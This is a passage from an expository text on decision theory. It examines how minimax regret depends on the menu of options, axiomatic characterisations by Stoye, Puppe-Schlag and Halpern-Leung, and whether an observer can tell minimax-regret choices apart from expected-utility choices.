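This construction also works for the menus that caused problems earlier. With S on the menu, H is still 10, and the values are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for S. S's maximum regret is 6, so it needs a value of 10 − 6 = 4, which is its payoff under every parameter. For F and G, H is also 10. F's value is 3, and G's is 8, from a mixture that puts probability 1/4 on the parameter where G's payoff is 2 and 3/4 on the one where it is 10.

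#### Environments with the same best payoff

If the best available payoff is H in every environment, a is zero for every policy. The probability of θ_π is then 1 whenever b is positive, and the construction becomes the one for maximin, which is equivalent to minimax regret in this case.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two give the same choice only in special cases. One such case is when the best achievable payoff is the same in every environment. When the best payoffs differ, the distribution may have to put some probability on θ+ to make up for the difference, where *a* is how much higher the best achievable payoff is at θ+ than at θ_π.

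The lotteries over the five rivals are an example. In every environment, some rival earns 100, so H is 100 and a is zero. A lottery whose largest probability is p has a maximum expected regret of 100p, and its value is its worst expected payoff, 100 − 100p. The value is highest when all five probabilities are 1/5. The menu is infinite and has no common scale k for the baseline construction, but that doesn't matter here.

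#### What the construction requires

The derivation does not require a finite menu or deterministic policies. If lotteries over A and B are allowed, the lottery that puts probability 5/7 on A has a maximum expected regret of 10/7. Its value is 60/7, or about 8.57, compared with 8 for A and 5 for B. The minimax-regret lottery is therefore the only policy with the highest value.

The construction requires that H and r be finite, that some environment offer the highest payoff H, and that each policy have an environment where its regret reaches its maximum, r. These conditions hold when there are finitely many parameters and the payoffs are bounded. They also hold for a compact parameter set if the best payoff and each policy's regret are upper semicontinuous in θ and H is finite.

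Suppose the problem is to estimate an unknown quantity θ from one measurement x. The payoff is minus the expected penalty, and the best payoff is zero for every θ. Reporting x has an expected penalty of 1 for every θ, so its value is −1 under any distribution. If the estimate instead shrinks x towards zero by a fixed proportion, its expected penalty grows without limit as θ gets larger, so its maximum regret is infinite and the formula is undefined for it.

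In the game where the larger number wins, the regret of some policies has a finite bound that it never reaches. Take a lottery that gives every whole number a positive probability. The adversary can bring its expected regret arbitrarily close to 2 by naming a large enough number, but the chooser always has some chance of having named a larger one. The distribution should give the lottery an expected payoff of 1 − 2 = −1, but no distribution over the whole numbers can do this because the lottery's expected payoff is above −1 in every environment.

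## The case against: minimax regret depends on the menu

Every construction so far has started from one given menu. Someone who maximises expected utility under a fixed distribution can compare policies A and B by their expected payoffs alone, without knowing what else is on the menu. Under minimax regret, a third policy can affect the comparison, because it may have the best payoff under some parameter, and regret is measured against that payoff.

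Suppose we add a policy C to the running example. C has a payoff of 9 under θ1 and −5 under the other two parameters.

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Payoff of B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Payoff of C | 9 | −5 | −5 | | 15 |

Adding C raises the best payoff under θ1 from 2 to 9, which adds 7 to the regret of both A and B there. A's maximum regret rises from 2 to 9, but B's rises only from 5 to 7. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from A to B, although C has the largest maximum regret of the three.

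No single distribution reproduces both choices. As before, A has the higher expected payoff when p3 is above 2/7, and B does when p3 is below it. At 2/7, an expected-utility maximiser could pick A from one menu and B from the other, but only out of indifference. Minimax regret ranks one option strictly above the other on both menus.

Giving each policy its own distribution doesn't help if those distributions stay the same when the menu changes, because the values of A and B then stay the same too. The mixture of two parameters from the previous section works on both menus only because it changes with the menu. Without C, it can give A's distribution a probability of 1/5 on θ1 and 4/5 on θ3, for a value of 8. With C on the menu, those probabilities become 9/10 and 1/10, even though A's payoffs are the same and nobody has learned anything about θ. A's value falls to 1, and B's falls from 5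 to 3.

Allowing lotteries complicates the example, because the minimax-regret lottery over all three policies assigns C probability 0.35. But if C's payoff under θ1 were 3 instead of 9, the minimax-regret lottery would assign C zero probability, yet including C would still lower A's probability from 5/7 to 4/7.

Adding a policy can also change the worst-case distribution. When a policy with payoffs of −20, −20 and 13 is added to A and B, the worst-case probability of θ3 rises from 2/7 to 26/29. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, contrast a least favourable prior, which is specific to one decision problem and depends on both the criterion and the available rules, with a Bayesian's prior, which describes beliefs and can be used for any decision.

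### Steering the choice with an option nobody takes

Minimax regret breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives here. As Anderson and Zachary state this condition, adding or changing an option should not affect the choice unless the chooser could pick that option. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. In his version of the condition, someone who would not choose an option from a small menu should not choose it from a larger one. Minimax regret violates this by rejecting B when the menu is A and B but picking it when C is added.

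The effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. In their first lemma, Anderson and Zachary claim that any policy that is strictly better than all the others under at least one parameter can always be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. The new option should be even better under that parameter and bad everywhere else. Every original policy then has a large regret under that parameter, but the favoured policy has the smallest because it was previously the best there.

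The lemma is true, but the option constructed in the proof is sometimes too weak. For B and θ1, the formula gives a policy with payoffs of 4, 0 and 0. A's maximum regret is then 4 and B's is still 5, because of θ3, so A remains the choice. The proof relies on the false assumption that B's regret under the other parameters is below a certain bound. We can correct it by making the new option beat the favoured policy by at least that policy's original maximum regret, and do badly enough elsewhere that nobody chooses it. B's original maximum regret is 5, so a payoff of 7 under θ1 is enough.

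Anderson and Zachary worry about this because planners often choose among projects that firms propose. A firm could propose a project it doesn't expect to build in order to help another project. Their example is Britain's National Grid, which used the rule each year to decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start.

They also give an example with three possible projects, X, Y and Z, and three scenarios. The planner can select any combination of projects, and their costs add up. A negative cost is a profit.

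| Selection | Cost in scenario 1 | Cost in scenario 2 | Cost in scenario 3 | Maximum regret if Z is available | Maximum regret if Z is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| X and Y | 0 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | −2 | 6 | |
| X and Z | −1 | 2 | −1 | 5 | |
| Y and Z | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | |
| All three | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | |

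The planner builds only Y if Z is available, and both X and Y if it isn't. The availability of Z therefore determines whether the planner builds X, even though the planner never builds Z. The combination of X and Y looks poor compared with the profit of 4 that Y and Z together would make in the third scenario.

One partial remedy is to measure each policy against the median payoff available under each parameter instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary note that their first lemma fails for this rule, because extreme payoffs have less influence on a median. But the choice still depends on the menu. In the running example, if we take the median of two payoffs to be their midpoint, A's largest shortfall from the median is 1 and B's is 2.5. Adding C changes these to 2 and 0, so the choice still moves from A to B. The median only limits the effect of C's payoff under θ1, so raising that payoff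 from 9 to 9,000 would make no further difference.

### Choices that go round in a circle

When the menu has only two policies, minimax regret picks the one with the largest advantage over the other in any one environment. Between A and B it picks A, whose largest advantage is 5, under θ3, while B's is 2. These pairwise choices can form a cycle. Anderson and Zachary construct one with three decisions, and the running example has one too if we replace C with a policy T with payoffs of 5, 4 and 6.

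| Menu | Maximum regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 2, B 5 | A |
| B and T | B 3, T 4 | B |
| T and A | T 4, A 5 | T |
| A, B and T | A 5, B 5, T 4 | T |

The chooser takes A over B, B over T, and T over A. No expected-utility ranking can produce this cycle, because it orders options by a number, their expected payoff. Maximum regrets are also numbers, so the ranking on any one menu has no cycles. The cycle appears only when we combine choices from different menus. In his 1954 book, Savage listed the failure to generate a "simple ordering" among the objections to minimax rules.

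Theorists therefore can't describe a regret minimiser's behaviour across menus with one ranking of all policies, so they use a choice function, which lists the acceptable options for each menu separately. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, give the example of a player, Ida, who thinks her opponent will play "right" with a probability of at least 1/4. She judges each action by its largest expected regret over the probabilities she allows. Her payoffs against "left" and "right" are 5 and 0 for action u, 3 and 0 for m, 1 and 3 for c, and 1 and 2 for d. With all four actions available, u, m and c tie. If u is removed, c alone is best, because m's largest expected regret stays at 3 while c's falls from 3 to 1.5. Restricting the probabilities therefore doesn't by itself remove the dependence on the menu.

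### Why independence leads back to fixed probabilities

Perhaps the maximum is to blame, and some other way of combining regrets would ignore irrelevant options without requiring probabilities. Anderson and Zachary's second lemma rules this out for a large class of rules. Suppose a rule gives each policy a score that depends only on its list of regrets, and picks the policy with the lowest score. The score must change continuously with the regrets and must never fall when a regret rises. The menu must have at least three policies, and changing the payoffs of one must never reverse the order of two others. The rule then minimises expected cost under some fixed probabilities. (The trivial rule that gives every policy the same score is an exception.)

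The proof starts from the fact that when a third policy raises the best payoff under one parameter, the regrets of both other policies under that parameter rise by the same amount. Independence therefore requires that adding the same numbers to two lists of regrets never changes which list has the lower score. Maximum regret violates this condition. Without C, the regrets are (2, 2, 0) for A and (0, 0, 5) for B, so A has the smaller maximum. Including C adds 7 to the first number in each list, which gives (9, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 5), so B now has the smaller maximum.

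Suppose two lists, R and R + a, have the same score. If the list halfway between them, R + a/2, scored lower than R, then adding a/2 to both would show that R + a scores lower than R + a/2, and so lower than R, which is a contradiction. The halfway list can't score higher either, for the same reason. The argument works for any other fraction, and continuity extends it to every point on the line through the two lists. Lists with equal scores therefore form flat surfaces. These surfaces are parallel, because adding the same numbers to every list on one surface produces another.

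With one fixed set of weights, the weighted sum of the regrets is constant on each of these surfaces. No weight is negative, because a larger regret never lowers the score. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, so the rule minimises expected regret and therefore maximises expected payoff.

This result is stronger than the reversal with C, which shows only that minimax regret isn't expected utility in Savage's sense. The second lemma shows that no continuous rule based on regrets satisfies independence unless it is expected utility. Anderson and Zachary extend the proof to regret measured against the mean payoff, but say they can't extend it to the median.

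### Conditions that minimax regret does satisfy

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is attractive, but so are some of the conditions that compete with it. Milnor's column linearity condition requires that adding the same amount to every policy's payoff under one parameter leave the ranking unchanged. Minimax regret satisfies this condition because the addition doesn't change any regrets, but maximin violates it. For example, adding 10 to the payoffs of both A and B under θ1 moves the maximin choice from B to A, because A's worst payoff is no longer under θ1.

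The table compares four rules on this condition and three others.

| Rule | Ignores an added policy | Ignores a constant added under one parameter | Ignores the splitting of a parameter into two | Treats all parameters alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, fixed unequal probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected utility, equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
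| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(For unequal probabilities, the two halves of a split parameter share its original probability.)

The second lemma explains part of this pattern. A regret-based rule that satisfies its conditions has fixed probabilities, and if the rule also treats all parameters alike, those probabilities must be equal. The ranking then depends on how finely someone has divided the parameters. Someone with no grounds for favouring any parameter must therefore give up something, and dependence on the menu isn't obviously the worst choice. Planners benefit greatly from a rule that ignores constants, such as costs their decision doesn't affect. Anderson and Zachary point out that if electricity planners minimised their maximum cost, their choice of generating capacity could depend on the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which that choice doesn't affect.

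Minimax regret also satisfies a weaker form of independence, which Puppe and Schlag call the independence of never-uniquely-best alternatives. Adding a policy can't change the ranking of the others if, under every parameter, some existing policy does at least as well. The compromise policy M, with payoffs of 1, 7 and 9, is never uniquely best, so A still ranks above B when M is added to the menu, even though M becomes the minimax-regret choice. The condition doesn't cover C, which is uniquely best under θ1.

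Puppe and Schlag prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies this condition, an independence condition, and some conditions that maximin also satisfies, such as treating parameters alike. The result holds if the payoffs of all the parameters overlap sufficiently. The independence condition concerns risks that the chooser can't avoid. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen policy takes effect or the chooser gets some other payoff that depends on θ but not on the choice. The ranking of policies should be the same as without the toss.

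Their proof uses a trick of Chernoff's, which we can apply to A and B. Let the unavoidable payoff be 8 under θ1, 2 under θ2 and 0 under θ3. Averaging it with each policy's payoffs gives 4, 4 and 5 for A, and 5, 5 and 2.5 for B. The best available payoff is now 5 under every parameter, so minimax regret agrees with maximin. Maximin picks A, whose worst payoff is 4, over B, whose worst payoff is 2.5. The weaker independence condition allows adding any policy with payoffs of 5 or less to this menu, and the proof needs only such additions to reach maximin. The condition about unavoidable risks then extends the result to the original menu.

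Stoye's (2011) *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* gives a related characterisation in terms of which options people choose from each menu. Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms in it, two of which replace full independence. The first is the condition about policies that are never uniquely best. Minimax regret satisfies it because adding such a policy doesn't change the existing regrets. The second applies when each policy's payoff is the same for every θ, and says that a new option may then affect the choice only if the new option is chosen. Minimax regret satisfies this too, because the policy with the highest payoff then has the smallest regret for every θ.

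Stoye also treats the violations as useful, because they help identify ambiguity. People who think in terms of regret but have one definite distribution in mind maximise expected utility and ignore irrelevant options, so if they react to irrelevant options, they don't have such a distribution. On this view, the switch from A to B is evidence about the chooser's uncertainty, and looking for a single distribution behind it would be a mistake.

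### Inferring a set of distributions instead of one

If one distribution can't represent the choices, a set of them may. Let a policy's score be its largest expected regret over the distributions in some set. Minimizing this score is equivalent to maximizing expected utility if the set contains only one distribution, and to minimax regret if it contains every distribution. Sets between these extremes describe people who know something about θ but not enough to settle on a single distribution. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, derives this rule as a special case of a theory of people who anticipate regret but can still judge some parameters to be more likely than others.

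When a theorem infers the set of distributions from a person's choices, as Savage's theorem infers a single distribution, economists call the distributions endogenous priors. The set is the same for every menu, although the distribution in it that gives a policy its largest expected regret can change with the menu. In this sense, probabilities that don't depend on the menu can represent minimax regret. But the representation takes a maximum over the whole set instead of averaging with one distribution. For minimax regret, the set also contains no information about the person's beliefs, because it includes every distribution.

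*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) refines the idea by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. A policy's expected regret under each distribution is multiplied by that distribution's weight, and the largest product is the policy's score. A distribution with a small weight can still determine the score, but only if the expected regret under it is very large. If all the weights are 1, the rule is the same as the unweighted one. Evidence can make some distributions matter less by lowering their weights.

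In their example, a robot has fallen down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check.

| | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Maximum regret | Maximum regret with the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
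| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000 | −20,000 | | 20,000 |

At first, checking has the smallest maximum regret. Halpern and Leung then add an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing. The robot doesn't take it, but now prefers to continue. Weighting the possibilities doesn't prevent this. Suppose the possibility of ten broken cupcakes has a weight of 0.6 and the other possibility has a weight of 1. Without the new option, the maximum weighted regret is 4,999 for checking and 6,000 for continuing. With it, the figures are 14,999 for checking, 10,000 for continuing and 12,000 for the new option, so the robot again switches to continuing.

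Halpern and Leung prove that a chooser's preferences on different menus fit this rule exactly when they satisfy ten axioms. Two of them are Stoye's weaker forms of independence. Another is an independence condition under which mixing every policy on the menu with the same policy preserves the chooser's preferences among them. Expected utility and all the regret rules satisfy this condition, but maximin doesn't. The theorem also shows that the preferences determine the weighted set, apart from differences that could never affect a choice. Plain minimax regret requires further conditions, including one that treats all the parameters alike.

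### Whether depending on the menu is a fault

Many defenders of minimax regret accept all of this and deny that it is a problem. Regret compares what one got with what one could have had, so it ought to depend on what was available. Without C, nobody could have got more than 2 under θ1, but with C on the menu, someone who chose A and got 0 has missed a payoff of 9. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, treats this dependence on opportunities as a "minimal" form of context dependence. The reply is most convincing when other people will judge the decision afterwards. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions once the results are known.

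The dependence is also narrower than it may seem. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, stress that a new option never changes anyone's regret if an existing option is better under every parameter. If someone with $10 is choosing between one $10 lottery ticket and two $5 tickets, the option of burning the money shouldn't affect the choice, and under minimax regret it doesn't. But such options can affect what real people choose. In an experiment they describe, 36% of 106 people preferred a Cross pen to $6 in cash. When the experimenters also offered an uglier pen to another 115 people, 46% took the Cross pen and only 2% took the ugly one. Minimax regret can't explain this, so anyone who defends its menu dependence as true to human psychology has to explain why people react to options that cause no regret.

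None of this fully answers Chernoff's objection. C had a payoff of 9 under θ1, but choosing it meant accepting −5 under the other two parameters. Someone who was right to reject C may have little reason to regret missing its best result.

The economist Charles Manski gives a more radical reply in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008). He argues that a decision maker wants to choose well from the options they actually have, and doesn't care what they would have chosen from another menu. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the available crops, and wouldn't gain anything by being consistent with decisions about crops that aren't for sale. Manski notes that Chernoff's only reason for his condition was his own feeling that it was right, and that Chernoff never argued that breaking it leads to worse results. The only rule Manski thinks everyone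 should accept when there are no probabilities is to avoid an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some.

He applies the same reasoning to cycles. Suppose a farmer has three fields. The first can grow corn or soy, the second can grow soy or lie fallow, and the third can grow corn or lie fallow. Corn earns 2 per field in one state and −1 in the other, soy earns −1 and 2, and a fallow field earns nothing. Planting soy in the first field, leaving the second fallow and planting corn in the third means choosing soy over corn, fallow over soy, and corn over fallow. These choices form a cycle, but they guarantee a total profit of 1 in either state, and no other plan is at least as good in both states and better in one. Minimax regret applied to the whole farm selects only this plan and the reverse cycle. Both have a maximum regret of 3, and every other plan has at least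 4.

Manski's argument is a good defence of using minimax regret, but it doesn't make minimax regret a form of expected utility. As he says, Savage's theorem concerns a person who already knows what they would choose from any menu, so refusing to consider other menus means giving up Savage's kind of representation. The constructions in the earlier sections still work, because each needs only one menu, but each may give different probabilities when the menu changes.

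His reply also assumes that the decision comes with a definite menu, but planners often have to decide where one decision ends and another begins. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects whose costs add up. Building a project costs 3 in the first scenario and nothing in the second, while not building it costs nothing in the first and 4 in the second. A planner who considers each project separately builds both, because a maximum regret of 3 is better than 4. A planner who considers them together finds maximum regrets of 8 for building neither, 4 for building one and 6 for building both, and so builds only one. Maximin has the same problem here. A planner who minimized expected cost under fixed probabilities would get the same answer either way, because the expected cost of two projects is the sum of their expected costs.

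## Whether a choice-dependent distribution is still expected utility

Menu dependence rules out a representation in Savage's sense, but a defender of minimax regret can accept this and still claim that the chooser averages payoffs using probabilities. This is arithmetically true for Λ(π), since each policy's value is an average of its payoffs with weights that add up to one. Whether that counts as expected utility depends on what else the weights can be used for besides producing the right ranking.

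### Reading the distribution as a belief

In Savage's theory, the chooser has one distribution P over θ, and the value of a policy is the sum over θ of P(θ)U(π, θ). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different formula in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. It uses the probability of each parameter given that one picks the policy:

V(π) = sum over θ of P(θ | π) U(π, θ).

This has the same form as expected payoff under Λ(π), and on a finite menu any Λ can supply the conditional distributions. Suppose the chooser gives each policy a positive probability of being picked. Multiplying those probabilities by the distributions Λ(π) gives a joint distribution over policies and parameters whose conditional distribution given each policy π is Λ(π). So believing Λ is consistent with the laws of probability.

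It is hard to see why anyone would hold beliefs that depend on their own choice in this way. In the mixture of two parameters, A's distribution can give θ1 probability 1/5 and θ3 probability 4/5, while B's distribution makes θ3 certain. Someone with these beliefs thinks θ1 has a one-in-five chance if they pick A and no chance if they pick B.

Perhaps the decision-maker thinks the world responds to their choice. Savage's theory can handle this if we redefine the unknown as a rule for how the world responds. We could give probability 1/5 to the rule "θ1 if A, θ3 if B" and 4/5 to "θ3 either way". This is a fixed distribution, and it gives A and B their values of 8 and 5. But it undermines the regrets it was meant to reproduce, because regret compares A with what B would have earned under the same θ, and a rule can give A and B different values of θ. If the world could respond in any way, A might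 get 0 where B would have got 8, and B might get 2 where A would have got 10. Both policies would then have a maximum regret of 8, so minimax regret would no longer favour A.

The other possibility is that θ is already settled and the choice is only evidence about it. Dennis gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copy is sure to make the same choice, Jeffrey's formula gives cooperating a value of 2 and defecting a value of 1. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. But the correlation has an explanation, since both players run the same program, while nothing similar links a planner's choice of power stations to future demand.

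Dennis argues that a shared cause isn't necessary, because information about the outcome can also create a correlation. His example is the friend with the broken-down car. A working engine is worth 25 to the friend and a mechanic costs 5, so the friend should attempt the repair himself only if he is at least 80% confident. He is 90% sure that the problem is water in the fuel, so he plans to fix that. If someone he trusts says that this plan will probably fail, he becomes 90% sure that the air intake is blocked and plans to fix that instead. But if they say that he has at most an even chance whatever he tries, every repair is worth at most 12.5, and he pays the mechanic. His plan and the fault were independent before he heard this, but afterwards each plan he considers is evidence against the fault it would fix.

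This is probably the best case for treating Λ(π) as a belief, but it needs an informant. For minimax regret, the informant would have to say something like "whatever you choose, your expected payoff is 10 minus your policy's maximum regret". It is hard to imagine what knowledge of θ would lead someone to say this.

The belief is even odder for lotteries. The same construction makes θ3 certain for the lottery that plays A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. The chooser therefore expects a payoff of 10 if the lottery selects A, but only 8 from picking A outright. They would have to believe that θ is more favorable to A when A is drawn at random than when they choose it themselves.

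Dennis also considers a reading on which such claims refer only to the strategy the agent actually adopts. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is a strategy that someone wrote on a chalkboard long ago, rather than a copy of the agent, and it happens to match the agent's strategy. If the agent changed its mind, the chalkboard would stay the same, so the agent should defect. On this reading, the agent has the same beliefs about the world whichever option it considers, as in Savage's theory. But those beliefs must fit the strategy the agent ends up choosing.

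We can apply this to regret by telling the chooser that the distribution maximizes their own expected regret. As before, whichever of A or B the chooser picks, the adversary's reply makes the other one better. The claim is therefore consistent only with the 5/7 lottery and a probability of 2/7 for θ3, which is the saddle point of the regret game. This makes the fixed worst-case distribution the more plausible candidate for a belief, although it is a belief about an opponent who has correctly anticipated the chooser.

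### What the format excludes

One could treat the distributions as a way to describe choices, not as beliefs. Nehring (2016) takes roughly this view of representation theorems in general, saying that they are meant to redescribe, compactly and conveniently, the behaviour that a set of axioms allows, not to explain it. But a redescription is informative only if it rules out some behaviour.

Under any fixed distribution, M's expected payoff exceeds A's by 1 − 2p3 and B's by 5p3 − 1. These differences can't both be negative, because p3 would have to be above 1/2 and below 1/5. So no fixed distribution ranks M last, and only four of the six strict rankings of A, B and M are possible. With policy-dependent distributions, all six are possible. This isn't surprising, since Λ has two free numbers for each policy, while a fixed distribution over three parameters has only two in total.

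Λ can rank a policy above another that has a higher payoff under every parameter, which neither a fixed distribution nor minimax regret can do. Adding 1 to each of A's payoffs gives a policy with payoffs of 1, 7 and 11. If Λ makes θ3 certain for A and θ1 certain for the new policy, A's value is 10 and the new policy's is 1, so A ranks higher.

So we learn very little about minimax regret from knowing that *some* Λ represents it. How one calculates that Λ is more interesting, and the common format is useful for comparing how different rules do this.

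| Rule | Λ(π) | What one needs to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The same for every policy | The chooser's probabilities |
| Insufficient reason | Uniform | The list of parameters |
| Maximin | All the weight on π's worst parameter | π's payoffs |
| Hurwicz's rule | α on π's worst parameter, the rest on its best | π's payoffs and α |
| Minimax regret | A mixture of π's regret-maximising parameter and the one with the highest payoff | π's payoffs and the best payoff on the menu under each parameter |

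Only minimax regret needs information about the other policies, which is why adding an option can change its ranking of the existing ones.

The format is also useful in machine learning. Dennis and colleagues describe training as a loop in which a program generates environments suited to the current policy and trains the policy in them. A developer can replace random environments with adversarial ones by changing only Λ, which doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs.

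### What an observer could detect

If we can't ask people what they believe and can only watch what they choose, we can't tell a minimax-regret chooser from someone who maximises expected utility by their choice from a single menu that allows lotteries.

The reason comes from the complete class theorem in statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the class of procedures that minimise expected loss under some prior. He showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure outside this class there is one inside it whose expected loss is no higher in any state. The hyperplane argument gave a similar result for finite problems, that for any unsupported policy, some lottery does better under every parameter.

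In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) calls someone who follows Wald's approach a "Waldian". He concludes that a Waldian's preferences may conflict with expected utility, but their choices never reveal the conflict, even if they use Wald's own minimax rule.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) illustrates this with a variant of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments. One urn contains 49 white balls and 51 black ones. A second contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. The chooser can bet on white from the first urn or on either colour from the second, for the same prize. The bet on the first urn wins with probability 0.49. Under any distribution over the unknown mix, at least one of the two bets on the second urn wins with probability at least 0.5, so nobody who maximises expected utility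 bets on the first urn.

Minimax regret picks the bet on the known urn. If the prize is worth 1, that bet has a maximum regret of 0.51, while each bet on the unknown urn has a maximum regret of 1, because all the balls might be the wrong colour. But Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that one can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, which wins with probability 0.5 whatever the urn contains. This has a maximum regret of 0.5, so a minimax-regret chooser who can commit to the toss prefers it. An observer can conclude only that an expected-utility maximiser could have made the same choice. Someone who thinks the two colours are equally likely would be willing to toss the coin, but would be just as happy to bet on either colour without it.

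A coin isn't always necessary. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider a trader who must place an order before knowing the price, setting how much to buy or sell at each price. The asset will turn out to be worth 1 or −1. A trader who is unsure of the probabilities and judges each trade by its worst case might buy below −1/2, sell above 1/2 and do nothing in between. Suppose prices between −1 and 1 are equally likely and tell the trader nothing about the asset's value. Buying at every price below 0 and selling at every price above it then earns 1/8 more on average, whatever the asset turns out to be worth, because the extra purchases and sales balance and the purchases happen at lower prices. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that in their model, if no expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk would choose an order, some other single order strictly beats it. Minimax regret never picks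 an option that another beats in every state, so it can't produce such an order.

#### Choices from several menus

Choices from more than one menu can reveal the difference, but they don't always. When only A and B are available, the minimax-regret lottery plays A with probability 5/7, which maximises expected utility only if p3 is 2/7. Adding the version of C that pays 3 under θ1, which the lottery doesn't use, lowers the probability of A to 4/7. An observer learns nothing from this change, because an expected-utility maximiser with p3 = 2/7 might mix A and B in any proportion.

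Suppose we instead add a policy W with payoffs of −20, −20 and 13. The minimax-regret lottery then plays A with probability 28/29 and W with probability 1/29. This lottery maximises expected utility only if A and W have the same expected payoff, but at p3 = 2/7, A's expected payoff is higher by more than 13. So although each choice maximises expected utility under some distribution, no single distribution works for both.

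*Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2012) nevertheless extends the argument to sets of decision problems. The result depends largely on whether the chooser treats the set as one problem. Suppose an experimenter asks for a choice from each of two menus, one containing A and B and the other A, B and W, and then tosses a coin to decide which choice to carry out. Someone who minimises the maximum regret of the whole plan could pick A for certain from the first menu, and A with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7 from the second. They never choose W, and both choices maximise expected utility under a distribution with p3 = 2/7. The saddle-point argument applies again because the chooser is selecting from a single menu of plans.

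Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether paying participants for one randomly selected decision hides their aversion to unknown probabilities. Their results suggest that about half of the participants with this aversion combined their decisions into one problem. An experimenter who wants to detect minimax regret therefore has to prevent participants from combining their decisions.

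*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) shows that a series of choices can violate expected utility even when each choice alone is consistent with it. The paper analyses the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. The subjects knew that the second state had probability 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the first and third. Suppose someone buys more of the second security than of the first, although the first is cheaper. Under expected utility, they must give the first state a probability below 1/3. If the prices of the first and third securities then swap, and the person buys more of the second security than of the now cheaper third, they must also give the third state a probability below 1/3. The two choices together are therefore inconsistent with expected utility, because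 the probabilities of the first and third states must sum to 2/3.

Dembo and colleagues score how well each subject's choices fit a theory by how much the budget would have to be cut before they fit, with 1 for a perfect fit. Only 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, and allowing unequal probabilities made little difference. On a weaker condition that models with several distributions can satisfy, 68.2% scored above 0.9. The study didn't test for regret minimisation, so a poor fit to expected utility doesn't show that a subject was minimising regret. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) give another reason for caution in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*. Their subjects made the usual Ellsberg choices in an experiment very close to Ellsberg's, but none of the classical models of aversion to unknown probabilities could explain those choices.

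### Learning from evidence

The coin toss in the urn example works only if the chooser sticks to the result. Once the coin selects black, they hold a bet with a maximum regret of 1, and the bet on the known urn looks better again. The same difficulty arises whenever someone makes a plan, receives evidence and then reconsiders.

In Savage's ladder example, replacing the ladder yields −1, using it yields 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, and a free test is right nine times in ten. If randomizing is allowed, the minimax-regret plan is to follow the test with probability 20/27 and to replace the ladder regardless of the result with probability 7/27. Under the worst-case distribution, the ladder is defective with probability 2/3.

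By Bayes' rule, a good result lowers this probability to 2/11, where using the ladder and replacing it both have an expected payoff of −1. A bad result raises the probability to 18/19, which makes replacing the ladder much better. So the plan remains optimal after either result.

Lim and Park prove this in general for maximin and minimax regret, provided the plan and the distribution form a saddle point. A plan's expected payoff is the probability-weighted average of its expected payoffs after each possible result. If another action did better after a result with positive probability, switching to it would improve the plan. This is impossible because the plan is already a best reply to the worst-case distribution.

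Someone who discards the distribution and applies minimax regret again after the test does much worse. After a good result, the ladder could still be sound or defective, so using it has a maximum regret of 9 and replacing it has a maximum regret of 2. They therefore replace it, as they also would after a bad result, so the test is useless. Starting with the set of all distributions and updating each one separately doesn't help either. As Lim and Park note, if the evidence is possible under every θ, the result is again the set of all distributions.

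Halpern and Leung avoid this by weighting each distribution by how well it predicted the evidence, relative to the best predictor. After a good result, the hypothesis that the ladder is sound has weight 1 and the hypothesis that it is defective has weight 1/9. The maximum weighted regret is then 1 for using the ladder and 2 for replacing it, so the chooser uses it. After a bad result, the maximum weighted regrets are 9 and 2/9, so the chooser replaces it.

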